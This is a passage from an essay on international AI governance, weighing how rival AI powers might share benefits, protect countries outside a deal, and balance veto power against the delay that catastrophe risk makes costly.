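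### Gifts that become weapons

In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974, and the two donors couldn't take back the help they had given.

Much of what AI rivals might share could also be used against the giver. A model that designs medicines may help to design poisons, and a data centre that trains a translation system can train a hacking system. Because the giver minds a rival's gains more when they are dangerous, fewer ways of dividing the benefits will satisfy both sides.

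One solution is for the leader in AI to share its model's results without handing over the model. It could give away a new vaccine, or let foreign doctors question the model over the internet. Online access also keeps each side's gains dependent on the other's, because the leader can cut off a country that breaks the agreement.

A leader that can cut off a country for cheating can also cut it off for voting against the leader at the United Nations. Open weights free the recipient from that threat, but the giver loses its leverage over the recipient's behavior. I don't think any design avoids this trade-off entirely. The rivals can make it less severe if each holds something the other needs, such as chips on one side and minerals on the other, so that a cut-off also hurts whoever starts it. They can also let a neutral panel decide when a cut-off is justified, if they can find one that both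 trust.

### Countries without a seat

The race also puts countries outside it at risk. Suppose a third country gets 20 if superintelligence arrives safely and 0 after a catastrophe. It expects 16 from the race and 19 from the pause, so it gains from the pause even if nobody consults it.

A different deal might leave the third country worse off. If the two racers merged their research, they might raise their combined prize from 140 to 160 but increase the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 25%. Their joint payoff would rise from 112 to 120, and they could divide the extra 8 so that both gained, but the third country's payoff would fall to 15. The deal is a Confucian improvement if only the signatories count. Zhao would reject it because everyone counts in tianxia, including the third country, which a treaty between the two powers could leave unprotected.

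This can happen on a smaller scale under November's chip rule. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials see a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass them on. Morrison Foerster note an exception for many companies with American headquarters, so an American firm in Malaysia may be able to buy chips more easily than a Malaysian one. That may give the five governments reason to agree with António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

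However, giving each country a seat with a veto would make agreement less likely and slower. If each country independently has a 95% chance of accepting a draft, two countries will both accept it about 90% of the time, but 29 countries, the number that founded WAICO, will all accept it only about 23% of the time. Redrafting also takes time. If the race carries a 4% chance of catastrophe each year, three more years of talks would expose every country to an 11.5% chance of catastrophe, including those that held out for better terms.

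The two racers could therefore sign first, provided that their agreement didn't increase the danger to anyone else and reserved part of the gains for countries outside it. This would remove the veto but keep most of what it was meant to protect. Outsiders would still need a way to check the first condition, since the racers would be judging their own safety. Countries such as Singapore and Brazil could supply some of the inspectors, which would let them assess the danger themselves. This might also suit Washington and Beijing, since neither is likely to accept a team made up of the other's officials.
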